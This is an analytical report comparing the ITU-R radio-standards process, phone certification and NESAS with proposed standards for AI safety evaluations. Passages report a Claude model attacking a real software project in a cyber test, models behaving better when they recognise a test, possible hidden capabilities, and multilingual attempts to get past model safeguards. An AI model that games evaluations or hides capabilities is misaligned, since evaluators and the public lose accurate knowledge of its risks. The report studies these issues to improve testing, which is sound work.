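The refusals are good evidence that ITU-R can reject a persistent proponent, and that one favourable report does not outweigh several unfavourable ones. The acceptance of DECT-2020 is harder to judge. No group reported a failure in 2021, but half could not confirm everything. ITU-R's summary does not identify which groups reached each conclusion. If ETSI's own group was one of the three that passed the technology, only two outside groups fully confirmed it. ITU-R had also warned evaluators that earlier and later reports might not be comparable, so the improvement since 2020 could be due to better information or to fewer completed tests.

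Giving a radio technology the benefit of the doubt when its evaluation is unfinished does little harm, because buyers can ignore a technology that performs badly. But an AI safety standard should require the developer to wait or keep its safeguards at the stricter level if evaluators run out of time. Otherwise a developer could benefit from handing over its model late and with poor documentation.

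The Canadian group recommended that proponents give evaluators everything they need before the evaluation begins. This rule matters even more for AI because the products change so quickly. A test for chatbots that answer questions does not fit an agent that uses a browser and a bank account, much as a test for base stations did not fit devices that relay messages. Developers will often know best how to set up their new products, but someone else should check the set-up they propose.

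### Whether the accepted 5G technologies met the requirements

Two reader comments under IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026) criticise the 5G approvals, but neither includes measurements. One claims that ITU-R approved the 3GPP, Indian and DECT-2020 technologies even though all three missed the requirements for delay and reliability.

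ITU's evaluation records contradict most of this. Ten groups confirmed that 3GPP's single radio interface met the requirements in all five environments, including the one for reliable links with little delay. Three groups confirmed the same for the Indian technology. The comment also gives 10 milliseconds as the limit for waking from an idle state, but the requirement was 20 and ITU-R only encouraged 10. For DECT-2020, the Indian group and the Wireless World Research Forum both calculated a transmission delay below 1 millisecond. The records give the criticism some support only on DECT-2020's reliability, which the Forum confirmed but the Indian group could not.

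The other comment makes a better objection, which is that 3GPP declared Release 16 frozen in June 2020 but did not finish that release's improvements for fast and reliable links until December 2022. If those dates are right, the official 5G standard existed for years before the specifications contained everything needed to deliver the promised performance. The evaluators may have calculated correctly but still told buyers little about the equipment available at the time.

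### Security tests for finished network equipment

The mobile industry tests finished products separately. Phones go through certification, and the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) covers network equipment. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs NESAS with 3GPP. 3GPP writes the security tests for each type of equipment, and laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for competent testing, carry them out. Auditors also examine how the manufacturer develops its products and handles newly discovered flaws.

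Under NESAS, a laboratory checks, for example, whether network equipment locks out someone who keeps guessing passwords and whether it leaves unnecessary network connections open. The laboratory also scans it for known flaws and sends it malformed messages to see whether it crashes. ITU-R left security out of its 20 requirements for 6G, but NESAS shows that the same industry can agree on security tests once there is a product to examine.

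NESAS does not prove that equipment is secure, because the laboratory tests only one version and an attacker may find a flaw that nobody knew to test for. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and may use its own if that laboratory is accredited. Operators read the reports and decide for themselves what to buy, though Germany has created a formal certificate based on NESAS.

NESAS is a closer precedent for AI evaluation than the evaluation of 6G candidates, because NESAS and AI evaluators both test products that already exist. NESAS also combines product tests with an audit of the company, and AI safety needs both. Developers could help write the tests, as manufacturers do in 3GPP, and accredited laboratories could run them. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and its results reliable. Even governments still find this difficult for AI safety tests.

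### What happened when AI safety institutes tested together

The international network of AI safety institutes ran three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, mainly to improve its methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that weren't in a text it had to use. The exercise showed that small differences in method, such as how a tester hosted the model, could change the results.

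Singapore led the second exercise, which covered ten languages, including English, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The testers gave two openly available models more than 6,000 translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, and tried to get round the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm. The testers used another AI model to grade the answers and had people review them, and the model's grades sometimes differed from the reviewers' judgements.

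The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyber attacks. The institutes used public tests and focused on problems with testing methods rather than on ranking the models. For example, an agent that doesn't commit fraud may have refused, or it may have been unable to use the software. If a score counts both as safe, a more capable model will score worse even if it is no more willing to commit fraud.

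Disagreement about grading could change whether a model passes. Suppose an automated grader catches every case of cheating but also labels 2% of honest runs as cheating. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs would then appear to cheat in about 2.8%, exceed a limit of 1% and fail. A standard would therefore have to set a maximum error rate for the grader and require people to check a sample of its decisions. To find the source of a disagreement, AI testers may have to reread thousands of transcripts, whereas the evaluators of DECT-2020 could trace theirs about waking time to a number in a published calculation.

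These exercises are encouraging evidence that institutes from different countries can run the same tests and learn from their differences. They are weaker evidence that the institutes could issue verdicts a developer's rivals would accept, because none of the three exercises decided whether a product could be released. China was not a founding member of the network, so the exercises also provide little evidence of whether American and Chinese testers would trust each other's results.

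### What evaluators need from the developer

Anyone can download and test an open model such as Llama 3.1. For a closed model, the developer decides who gets access, when and to what. An evaluator with an ordinary account can measure how the public version responds to requests. Measuring the model's full capability requires a version without safeguards, such as the ones AISI had for Zero Energy. To investigate why the model behaved as it did, the evaluator may need its written reasoning, details of its training or access to its internal workings.

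The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. In return, OpenAI had given METR unusually detailed information. But a reader cannot know what an evaluator would have written without such a condition, and a competitor has even less reason to trust the report.

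ITU-R avoids much of this problem because a proponent seeking recognition must submit a full description, which ITU publishes. AI developers would not publish their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone could use to run a copy. But they could let evaluators work under supervision on the developers' own computers. A standard could set the minimum access and time for each kind of test, and let developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not conclusions, from a report. Developers that already work with AISI and CAISI have accepted some of these arrangements. They would risk more by giving the same access to a laboratory that also works for their competitors.

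### Secret tests

AI safety testers have to keep the most dangerous tasks secret. They therefore lose the main protection of the 6G process, which is that outsiders can check the evaluators' work for mistakes.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024. The agency can judge whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, but it cannot publish the knowledge behind that judgement. In 2025 the two organisations developed a filter for dangerous conversations. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could safely share, and Anthropic built and tested the filter with artificial conversations, without receiving the secrets behind the list.

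An international standard could similarly specify the procedure, task categories and report format, while each government kept its own tasks private. Two governments could then test the same model separately and compare their conclusions. If they disagreed, neither could easily examine the other's tasks, so they would need to share some less sensitive tasks to find out whether their testers were equally skilled. This might work for the UK and the United States, which already test models together. The United States and China would probably have to share only tests that neither considers dangerous.

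### Models that recognise a test

A radio design behaves the same whether or not someone is evaluating it, but an AI model may detect that a task looks artificial and behave better than it would in real use. It could also hide a capability, though this is harder to establish.

AISI investigated an incident in one of its own cyber tests, in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. It replayed the situation with several models. Its October 2026 report found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether the improvement is real or the newer models have become better at recognising tests.

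The error can be large. Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests, behaves perfectly in those, and cheats in 5% of the rest. Its measured cheating rate will be 1%, but it will cheat in 5% of real tasks if it never mistakes them for tests. Running more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

Volkswagen's diesel cars used software, without any AI, that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval procedure. AI evaluators can likewise build tests from records of real work, and developers can check a model's behaviour after release. But real use is a poor place to look for rare and catastrophic behaviour, because people might first observe it when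 it causes a disaster.

Evaluators can count how often a model mentions being tested, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. In 2025 Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It weakened the patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. Outside groups can repeat this experiment only with access to the model's internal workings, which developers rarely give. Until more developers do, an outside laboratory that reports a low cheating rate should also report the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested. A standard could require that figure now.

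## Why anyone follows a voluntary standard

A standard could require laboratories to report that figure, but developers would be free to ignore the standard. Companies are also free to ignore ITU-R's Recommendations, yet almost every 5G phone follows specifications that ITU-R recommends. The premise about voluntary adoption depends on why phone companies comply, and ITU's approval is a small part of the reason.

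### From the Recommendation to a phone

ITU-R first published its 5G Recommendation, M.2150, in February 2021. The latest version, ITU's *Detailed specifications of the terrestrial radio interfaces of International Mobile Telecommunications-2020 (IMT-2020)* (2026), lists four technologies that the 5G radio interfaces "should be". Two come from 3GPP, one comes from India's TSDSI, and one combines DECT-2020 with 3GPP's 5G radio. For most details, it refers readers to documents that outside organisations publish and update. ITU says this avoids duplicate work and was the best way to meet a tight schedule.

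After 3GPP freezes a release, its regional partners publish the specifications as standards, but publication doesn't oblige anyone to build phones that follow them.

Most of the pressure to follow the standard comes from mobile operators, because a faulty phone causes problems on their networks. No operator could test every phone with every network it might roam onto, so the industry shares the work. A 3GPP group called RAN5 writes conformance tests, and the Global Certification Forum (GCF), an industry body that has certified devices since 1999, uses them. 3GPP's *5G device certification* (2018) lists what the first 5G tests had to cover, including transmission, reception, positioning and the messages a phone exchanges with the core network. Hill explains in *How GCF supports the 5G device ecosystem* that certification also tests antenna performance and whether a phone works on several manufacturers'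 networks. By January 2024, the programme covered 20 bands of 5G frequencies and more than 250 combinations of 4G and 5G bands, according to GCF's *3GPP Wireless Devices*.

North American operators set up a similar scheme, PTCRB, whose full operator members require certification for every device. T-Mobile's *Smartphone and Tablet Certification* also requires a phone to contain a chipset that T-Mobile has certified and to pass tests at a laboratory that T-Mobile has approved. A manufacturer that skips these steps breaks no ITU rule, but it loses some of the world's largest phone buyers.

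Product law adds a second reason to follow a voluntary standard. In the European Union, radio equipment must meet legal requirements on, for example, safety and interference. A manufacturer can prove in its own way that its equipment meets them, but the law presumes that equipment conforms if it follows certain European standards, as Eleos Compliance's *Summary of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2499* explains. Following these standards is therefore voluntary but usually cheaper than proving conformity another way. The EU's AI Act uses the same method.

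### What the Radio Regulations bind

ITU's *Administrative Regulations Collection* traces the Radio Regulations, a treaty, back to 1906. World radio conferences revise it every three to four years, and ITU sets the general scope of each agenda four to six years ahead. Most of the current edition took effect on 1 January 2025. One of the four volumes of ITU's *Radio Regulations* (2024) contains the ITU-R Recommendations that the treaty makes binding by reference, and M.2150 is not among them.

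Governments carry out the treaty by licensing frequencies to operators and setting limits on power and interference. An operator that exceeds the limits can be fined or lose its licence. The treaty identifies some bands for IMT, but this gives IMT no priority and does not exclude other uses.

Governments don't have to wait for ITU-R before they license a band. In October 2021 Working Party 5D failed to agree on a revision of its Recommendation on mobile frequencies, which delayed approval until at least November 2022. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the American regulator was considering new licences anyway.

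### What ITU recognition gained DECT-2020

DECT-2020 had a difficult evaluation before ITU-R accepted it in 2022, so its backers had reason to expect something in return. Andreas Zipp, then chairman of the DECT Forum, said in ITU's *Fourth radio interface technology added to 5G standards* (2022) that inclusion "affirms the significance of this technology". He did not mention any legal right or customer gained through inclusion.

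Access to spectrum would be a more concrete gain. On 2 December 2025 the European Commission opened the frequencies between 3.8 and 4.2 GHz to local networks, such as those in factories. Its *Durchführungsbeschluss (EU) 2025/2425 der Kommission* (2025), the German text of Decision 2025/2425, gave member states until 30 September 2026 to make the band available and until 31 December to report on progress. The new networks must share the band and protect satellite ground stations and the altimeters that aircraft use for landing from interference.

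The DECT Forum, in *EC Decision 2025/2425 Paves the Way* (2025), welcomed the decision and thanked the Commission for acknowledging the technology's "unique benefits". But the decision's recitals, which explain its reasons, mention DECT-2020 only once, beside 3GPP's technologies, as an example of what the technical conditions allow (Europalov, *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsbeslutning (EU) 2025/2425*, 2025). Those conditions are technology neutral, and neither the recitals nor the articles require ITU recognition. Even EUHT, the Chinese technology that ITU-R turned down, could in principle use the band if it kept to the limits.

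ITU-R's recognition may still have helped DECT-2020 get regulators' attention. But ETSI, an official European standards body, had developed the technology, and that might have been enough. DECT-2020 also had frequencies to use before ITU-R recognized it. When ITU-R accepted the technology, ETSI (2021) promoted its free access to spectrum around 1.9 GHz, which older cordless phones already used.

Products followed slowly. In February 2026, four years after ITU-R recognised the technology, Legrand and Schneider Electric demonstrated DECT-2020 equipment from different companies working together in a building. The DECT Forum's *Legrand and Schneider Electric demonstrate world's first NR+ interoperability demo* describes this as the first such demonstration. The network connected about 80 devices, whereas ITU-R had tested whether the technology could serve a million per square kilometre.

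### A recognised technology that nobody wanted to build

India's 5Gi had even less commercial success. TSDSI designed it to cover large rural areas with fewer base stations, and ITU-R included it in the first version of M.2150. *India's Own 5G Technology*, by the Indian government telecoms institute NTIPRIT, reports that suppliers including Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung resisted it because a second kind of 5G would cost more and reduce economies of scale. Two of India's largest operators, Jio and Airtel, also objected. They told the government that there was no range of devices for 5Gi and that making it compulsory would raise smartphone prices, according to *Vodafone Idea to use 5Gi (ITU M.2150-LMLC) in trials* on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog.

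In December 2021, 3GPP and TSDSI agreed on a merger under which 3GPP would make two changes to its specifications and TSDSI would stop updating 5Gi in ITU-R (3GPP, 2021). The merger was complete by April 2022 (TSDSI, 2022). ITU's list, M.2150, still included 5Gi as a separate technology in February 2026, so a technology's presence on the list shows little about whether anyone uses it.

Recognition may have gained India some bargaining power, though. According to NTIPRIT, India tried and failed to get its ideas into 3GPP's specifications, then succeeded at ITU, and 3GPP accepted the changes only after that. NTIPRIT is hardly neutral, and 3GPP might have accepted them anyway, but the order of events is consistent with ITU recognition having helped. ITU approval of an AI evaluation method could help its sponsors in the same way. The Chinese-backed benchmarking standard that ITU adopted in 2025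 might give China more influence over what other standards bodies write, even if no American developer ever uses it.

### Two reasons to have a standard

Companies had a strong reason to use 3GPP's version of 5G and almost none to use India's, although ITU-R recognised both. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000), by political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, offers a way to explain this. It distinguishes standards that solve a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making the same choice, from standards that deal with a Prisoners' Dilemma, in which each party gains by breaking a rule that benefits them all.

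Suppose two phone makers must choose between designs A and B. If both choose A, the first earns 4 and the second 3. If both choose B, the amounts are reversed. If they choose differently, their phones can't connect and each earns 1. They will argue about which design to use, but once the first has committed to A, the second earns 3 by following and 1 by refusing, so nobody has to enforce the standard.

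Suppose two AI developers each have a new model that did badly in a safety test. If both delay release to fix the problem, each earns 3. If both release, each earns 1, because accidents damage the whole market. If only one releases, it earns 4 and its rival earns 0. Whatever the rival does, a developer earns 1 more by releasing, so a voluntary agreement to delay would be unstable. A penalty of more than 1 for releasing would make delay the better choice. If the authorities caught only one violation in four, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

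Abbott and Snidal also separate problems that products cause from problems that arise when governments make different rules. Combining the two distinctions gives four types of standard. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, apply them to AI:

- Standards for technical connection make products work together, as a common railway gauge does. AI has needed few of these so far.
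- Standards for transactions make dealings between organisations easier. Common licences for sharing open models are an example.
- Standards against physical harm limit damage to others, such as pollution. Most AI safety and ethics standards belong here.
- Standards that bridge national rules help a company satisfy several governments at once.

The 6G radio specification is mainly a standard for making equipment work together, and companies want it regardless of what ITU recommends. The industry relies on regulators and certification to limit harm. PTCRB certification, for example, gives operators confidence that a roaming partner's phones will not harm their networks. An operator has both the motive and the power to reject a harmful phone.

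AI safety evaluations mostly serve to limit harm, so developers will need more outside pressure to follow a standard than phone makers do. Treating the choice as a Prisoners' Dilemma exaggerates how much more, because a developer whose model causes an accident may lose customers and face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to test even if nobody else does. A shared format for test reports would also save work for a developer that sells in several countries. These incentives favour running tests and publishing results, but they are weaker when a bad result would mean delaying a profitable model, especially if most of the possible harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

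Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and heard that adoption was generally low. One exception was the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic and others had begun to use. Interviewees also said they felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents from standards bodies, industry groups and safety institutes. The interviews took place before the main AI laws took effect and focused on bias in language models, so they are only indirect evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities. Better evidence is hard to get for now because no public data show which companies use which standards.

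### What the laws and markets require

Several laws and commercial arrangements could supply the missing pressure on AI developers. The table sets out where each stood in December 2026.

| Source of pressure | Status | What it requires on evaluations | Link to outside standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Evaluation of models that pose systemic risk, including adversarial tests | Calls for standardised protocols; following a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity |
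| EU code of practice | Voluntary, published July 2025 | State-of-the-art evaluations, usually with independent evaluators | No common set of tests or pass marks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developer describes how it takes account of national and international standards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
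| US federal policy | Voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI | No general duty to pass a test before release | CAISI's own methods and guidance |
| US government purchasing | Contract rules on political neutrality and accuracy | No general test for dangerous capabilities | General preference for voluntary consensus standards |
| Insurance | Small market, with some insurers excluding AI | Depends on the policy | Some cover depends on a private standard |
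| Trade rules | In force since 1995 | None | Governments should base product rules on international standards |

The AI Act is the strongest of these laws. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If European standards bodies wrote a suitable evaluation standard and the Commission accepted it, developers that followed it would be presumed to comply, as are makers of radio equipment that follow accepted standards. But Europe's JTC 21 has concentrated on high-risk uses, and a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Roberts and Ziosi say Europe will adopt some ISO and IEC standards directly but found others inadequate for the Act, so following an international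 evaluation standard would not automatically give developers the same presumption.

Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign that chapter agree to bring in independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to decide in advance how much risk they will accept and not to go ahead if a model exceeds that level. Each developer chooses its own level, so two signatories can treat the same test result differently.

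SB 53 also relies on commitments that developers write themselves. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework, follow it and explain how they approach outside standards and third-party assessments. A developer could probably comply by saying it uses few outside standards. Still, every covered company would have to consider what to write about a new evaluation standard, which would give the standard an immediate use. New York amended the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, but developers there will have 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

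The fines differ much more than the duties. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the AI Act allows up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion had a new model that would add 10%, each day of delay would cost it about $2.7 million, more than California's maximum fine. The EU's maximum would be $300 million, or about 110 days of delay. If the developer put the chance of paying it at one in four, the expected fine would equal about 27 days of delay. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would hurt it in other ways, but of the two fines, only the European one is large enough to change a decision about release.

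American federal policy could weaken the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he asked for a federal law to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the prospect of a court case gives developers a reason to do no more than the minimum. CAISI's tests partly offset this by giving companies practice at working with outside evaluators, although a company can decline to take part.

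Buyers can require more than the law does. Large customers, including government agencies, may refuse to order a product unless it meets a standard (Buthe, 2010, *Standards for Global Markets*). In telecoms, an international group of governments expects in its certification principles that some countries may require certified equipment for public and military networks (GCOT, 2025). A White House circular, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, sets a general policy that American agencies should prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards the government writes for itself. An agency that wanted safety tests in its AI contracts would therefore have good reason to use a finished international standard. But the American government's rules for buying language models, issued in December 2025, focus on truthfulness and political neutrality. A powerful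 buyer can also ask for a model with fewer safeguards.

Private buyers have less influence over AI developers than operators have over phone makers. Roberts and Ziosi explain that a few dominant customers can impose a standard on their suppliers, but that customers for general-purpose AI are spread across many industries. Their interviewees also doubted the value of certifying a model that changes soon afterwards, and some thought it better to certify the organisation.

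Insurers have enforced safety standards before. In the 1890s American fire insurers helped start what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, now connects insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes regular outside testing. Other insurers are moving away from the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance suits frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent that issues wrong refunds, because insurers can learn from past claims. Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers would have few past claims to learn from, and the losses could be more than the developer or its insurer could pay.

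Trade rules press governments, rather than developers, to follow international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, countries should base their product rules on international standards where these exist. Article 2.4 lets them depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate, and Roberts and Ziosi note that rules often diverge in practice. The EU followed the agreement's notification procedure when it opened the 3.8–4.2 GHz band, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Decision* (2025) gave other countries two months to comment. But the agreement covers goods, and companies mostly sell frontier AI as an online service, so it would support an AI evaluation standard less than it supports a radio standard.

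### Whether AI has anything like spectrum

One weakness in the comparison with 6G is that governments control the spectrum every mobile operator needs, while AI developers need no such permission. Spectrum licences mainly help limit harm, because a regulator can find an illegal transmitter and shut it down, and AI safety evaluations need that kind of enforcement. Control of spectrum does less to explain why companies follow ITU standards, since Decision 2025/2425 lets them use a band without ITU recognition, and 5Gi failed despite having it.

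The strongest reply is that frontier AI depends on computing capacity, which governments could control in a similar way. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in large data centres that are hard to hide. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the United States already restricts their export. A government could require safety evaluations before a developer used its data centres for a larger training run or offered a new model to millions of people.

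This would work less well than a spectrum licence. A rule based on the number of operations becomes outdated as better methods produce more capable models with less computing. Europe and California already use thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run it on their own machines, and a data centre licence cannot undo that. Geography is a bigger difficulty. A transmitter in Germany interferes mostly with people nearby, so a German licence deals with most of the problem. But a model in a data centre abroad, which Germany does not control, can help someone attack a German hospital.

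Cloud companies could refuse to host models that lack a satisfactory evaluation, much as mobile operators refuse uncertified phones. But an operator suffers when a bad phone disrupts its network, whereas a cloud company earns money from a popular model even if it harms someone else. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they aren't neutral gatekeepers. Banks may be better placed to do this for AI agents. A bank that has to refund customers after an agent makes unauthorised payments has a direct reason to accept only agents that have passed a test for such behaviour.

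Market access is a better substitute for spectrum than computing capacity is, because the EU already controls it by law. The Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and, if necessary, order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. A developer could withhold its models from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, but it would give up customers in 27 countries.

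European rules on evaluations might also spread further than other product rules, because a company can sell different products in different places, but once it has tested a model for Europe, it has the results everywhere. Roberts and Ziosi consider it unclear whether companies will apply European AI standards in other countries. Companies are more likely to reuse the tests than the safeguards, because testing less elsewhere saves little, while a less restricted model may win customers. The Act also largely leaves out models used only inside a company, so a developer could use a dangerous model for its own research before European law required any evaluation.

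## How standards are revised and how fast

The AI Act asks developers for evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so a standard full of outdated tests would do little to help them comply. Using the ITU-R process for AI safety evaluations assumes that a standards body could update its text as fast as AI changes. The mobile industry updates some of its texts that quickly, but ITU-R does not write them.

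### Generations, revisions and corrections

Mobile standards change at three speeds. A new generation, with new requirements, arrives about every ten years. Within a generation, ITU-R revises its Recommendation on the recognised technologies about every one to two years. 3GPP changes the underlying specifications every three months.

ITU has approved four editions of M.2150, the 5G Recommendation, in February 2021, February 2022, December 2023 and February 2026. The second came quickly because ITU-R made a one-time exception, which it called a focused revision, to allow DECT-2020 and EUHT back into evaluation. In a general revision, the usual procedure, ITU-R sends a circular letter inviting everyone to submit updates and new technologies, and a new candidate goes through the whole process.

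General revisions take much longer. Working Party 5D announced one in June 2021 and planned to finish it in June 2023, according to ITU. Approval came in December 2023, 30 months after the announcement.

The next revision will take at least as long. The ITU opened it in July 2025, inviting new 5G technologies and reminding proponents that it expected 6G proposals from 2027 (ITU, 2025). The detailed schedule is in ITU (2023), which evidently dates from 2025 despite its printed year. Organisations whose technologies are already in the Recommendation announce their changes in February 2026, explain them in May and deliver the full text by January 2027. Working Party 5D makes its last check in June 2027. Study Group 5 then has no meeting until 2028 because of the world radio conference, so the finished text will wait at least six months for adoption.

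3GPP makes its quarterly changes through change requests, which any member can propose, according to 3GPP's *Change Requests*. Under ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the member must name the exact version to be changed, give a reason, describe what would happen if the text stayed the same, and classify the request, for example as a correction or a new feature. The responsible working group settles the wording, the group above it accepts or rejects the request as a whole, and support staff issue a new version. A correction to a frozen release must normally be essential, for example because it fixes an error that affects a common situation.

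*What SA#112 decided*, an analysis of the records of one 3GPP meeting in 2026, counts 689 change requests to 114 specifications. Most were for the two newest releases, but at least 43 were for older ones. The meeting lasted four days, so delegates working eight hours a day on nothing else would have had less than three minutes for each request. They therefore rely on the working groups to check the details beforehand.

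### Why ITU-R can afford to be slow

A company that proposed a new 5G technology in 2025 had to meet the 2017 requirements. Resolution 65-1 allows ITU to review its requirements as technology advances and issue new versions, and the ITU process for 6G allows the same. But ITU-R still uses the original editions for 5G.

Old requirements do little harm because most of them set minimums. A network that doubles its speed still passes a minimum-speed test, and the test still excludes designs that are too slow. An out-of-date Recommendation also does little harm, because manufacturers build from 3GPP's specifications. According to a reader comment on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, the first two editions of M.2150 lacked 3GPP's improvements for fast and reliable links. Even if that is correct, no manufacturer had to wait for ITU-R before using those improvements.

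Fixed requirements also help companies plan. *Will there be a 7G?* argues that a generation is partly a way to coordinate investment by chip makers, equipment suppliers, operators and regulators. It also considers a future in which networks improve continuously, as cloud software does, and may not need a new generation. AI models already improve this way. A developer can release a new model whenever it is ready, without waiting for competitors or for customers to replace their equipment.

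### How quickly AI safety tests go out of date

A test of a dangerous capability is most useful while some models pass and others fail. Once every leading model passes, the test still proves that they have the capability, but it can't show whether the next model is more dangerous.

Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, became saturated in about 18 months, meaning that scores had little room left to rise. Stanford researchers published it in August 2024, when the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without help. The American and British institutes used it that year to test models before release. Anthropic later reported that, with ten attempts per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 36% in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% that September. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of them and that the company's cyber tests were saturated.

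AISI's cyber ranges are harder, but they are also becoming too easy for the best models. A model first completed "The Last Ones" in the spring of 2026, and by 1 December two models had beaten its harder successor, Zero Energy, on every completed run. Evaluators can still use Zero Energy to identify a model that needs strong safeguards, but they can no longer use it to rank the best models by skill.

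Roberts and Ziosi report that ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. If a committee had started writing Cybench into a standard on the day the test came out, it would have finished in February 2026 at the earliest, just as the test stopped being informative. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, including one in which an outside organisation writes a specification and submits it for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider these still too slow for AI, and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to shape a standard in their own interests.

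Wider participation can slow standards work further. Some interviewees complained that latecomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months, the length of ISO's shortest schedule, to become comfortable with the process.

### What the 6G calendar would mean for AI

The number of models released while a committee works depends on which ones count as new. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December 2026, with at least GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in between. That is roughly one new version every three months, and probably more often, since this count may leave some out. Anthropic had six releases between February and November 2025, or about one every two months.

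The table applies both rates to three developers, starting from the month in which Working Party 5D agreed the 6G requirements.

| 6G milestone | Date | New models, one per developer every three months | New models, one per developer every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements agreed | February 2026 | 0 | 0 |
| Submissions open | February 2027 | 12 | 18 |
| Submissions close | February 2029 | 36 | 54 |
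| Evaluation reports due | October 2029 | 44 | 66 |
| Decision on candidates | February 2030 | 48 | 72 |
| Recommendation completed | June 2030 | 52 | 78 |

An AI standard would need only the requirements and test methods, but for 6G those alone took just over three years. At the same rates, 36 to 54 new models would come out in that time.

Most new models would not require a new standard. Whether a standard stays current depends on how long its tests remain useful compared with how long it takes to agree on them. Cybench remained useful for about 18 months, and two models beat Zero Energy well under a year after it was built. A standard that named either test and took three years to write would be out of date when published. ITU-R's schedule is therefore too slow for standards that name tests of dangerous capabilities.

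The comparison with the ITU-R process holds better for requirements that do not depend on how capable the models are. Rules on recording the model version, disclosing which safeguards were off or letting an operator stop an agent could last for years, and so could the statistical requirements. A 1% limit on cheating requires the same 299 runs without cheating however capable the agent is, although the tester may need new situations to test it in.

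### A stable standard with a changing test list

An AI safety standard could be split into two layers, one of lasting rules and one listing tests that experts update every few months. 6G seems to be only a partial precedent, because ITU-R's requirements, which serve as the test, stay fixed while 3GPP revises its specifications for the product. Updating the AI test list would change the test itself, and therefore what counts as safe.

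Phone certification is a closer precedent. 3GPP's RAN5 group adds conformance tests as phones gain new functions. This works partly because the specification determines the right answer, so a test can check whether a phone sends the required message. AI testers would have to agree on what counts as dangerous before they could update a test for it.

#### Who would own the test list

Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal standards bodies work with faster organisations on detailed tests. They report that MLCommons already has a formal liaison with the ISO and IEC committees on AI, while the safety institutes' links with standards bodies appear weak.

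The institutes would still be better owners of the tests for dangerous capabilities. They can handle secret material and, unlike several MLCommons members, don't sell the models under test. But China would find it hard to accept a list controlled by a network of institutes it did not help found. MLCommons could more easily maintain tests of cheating or harmful replies, which need secrecy mainly to stop developers from training on the answers.

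#### How an update would take effect

How quickly a new test list takes effect would depend on how the main standard refers to it. ISO's drafting rules distinguish dated references, which point to one edition of another document, from undated references, which point to the latest. If the main standard used a dated reference, a new test list would have no effect until the committee revised the standard, which would defeat the purpose of keeping the list separate. An undated reference would let the new list apply at once, but it would also give the list's owner considerable power.

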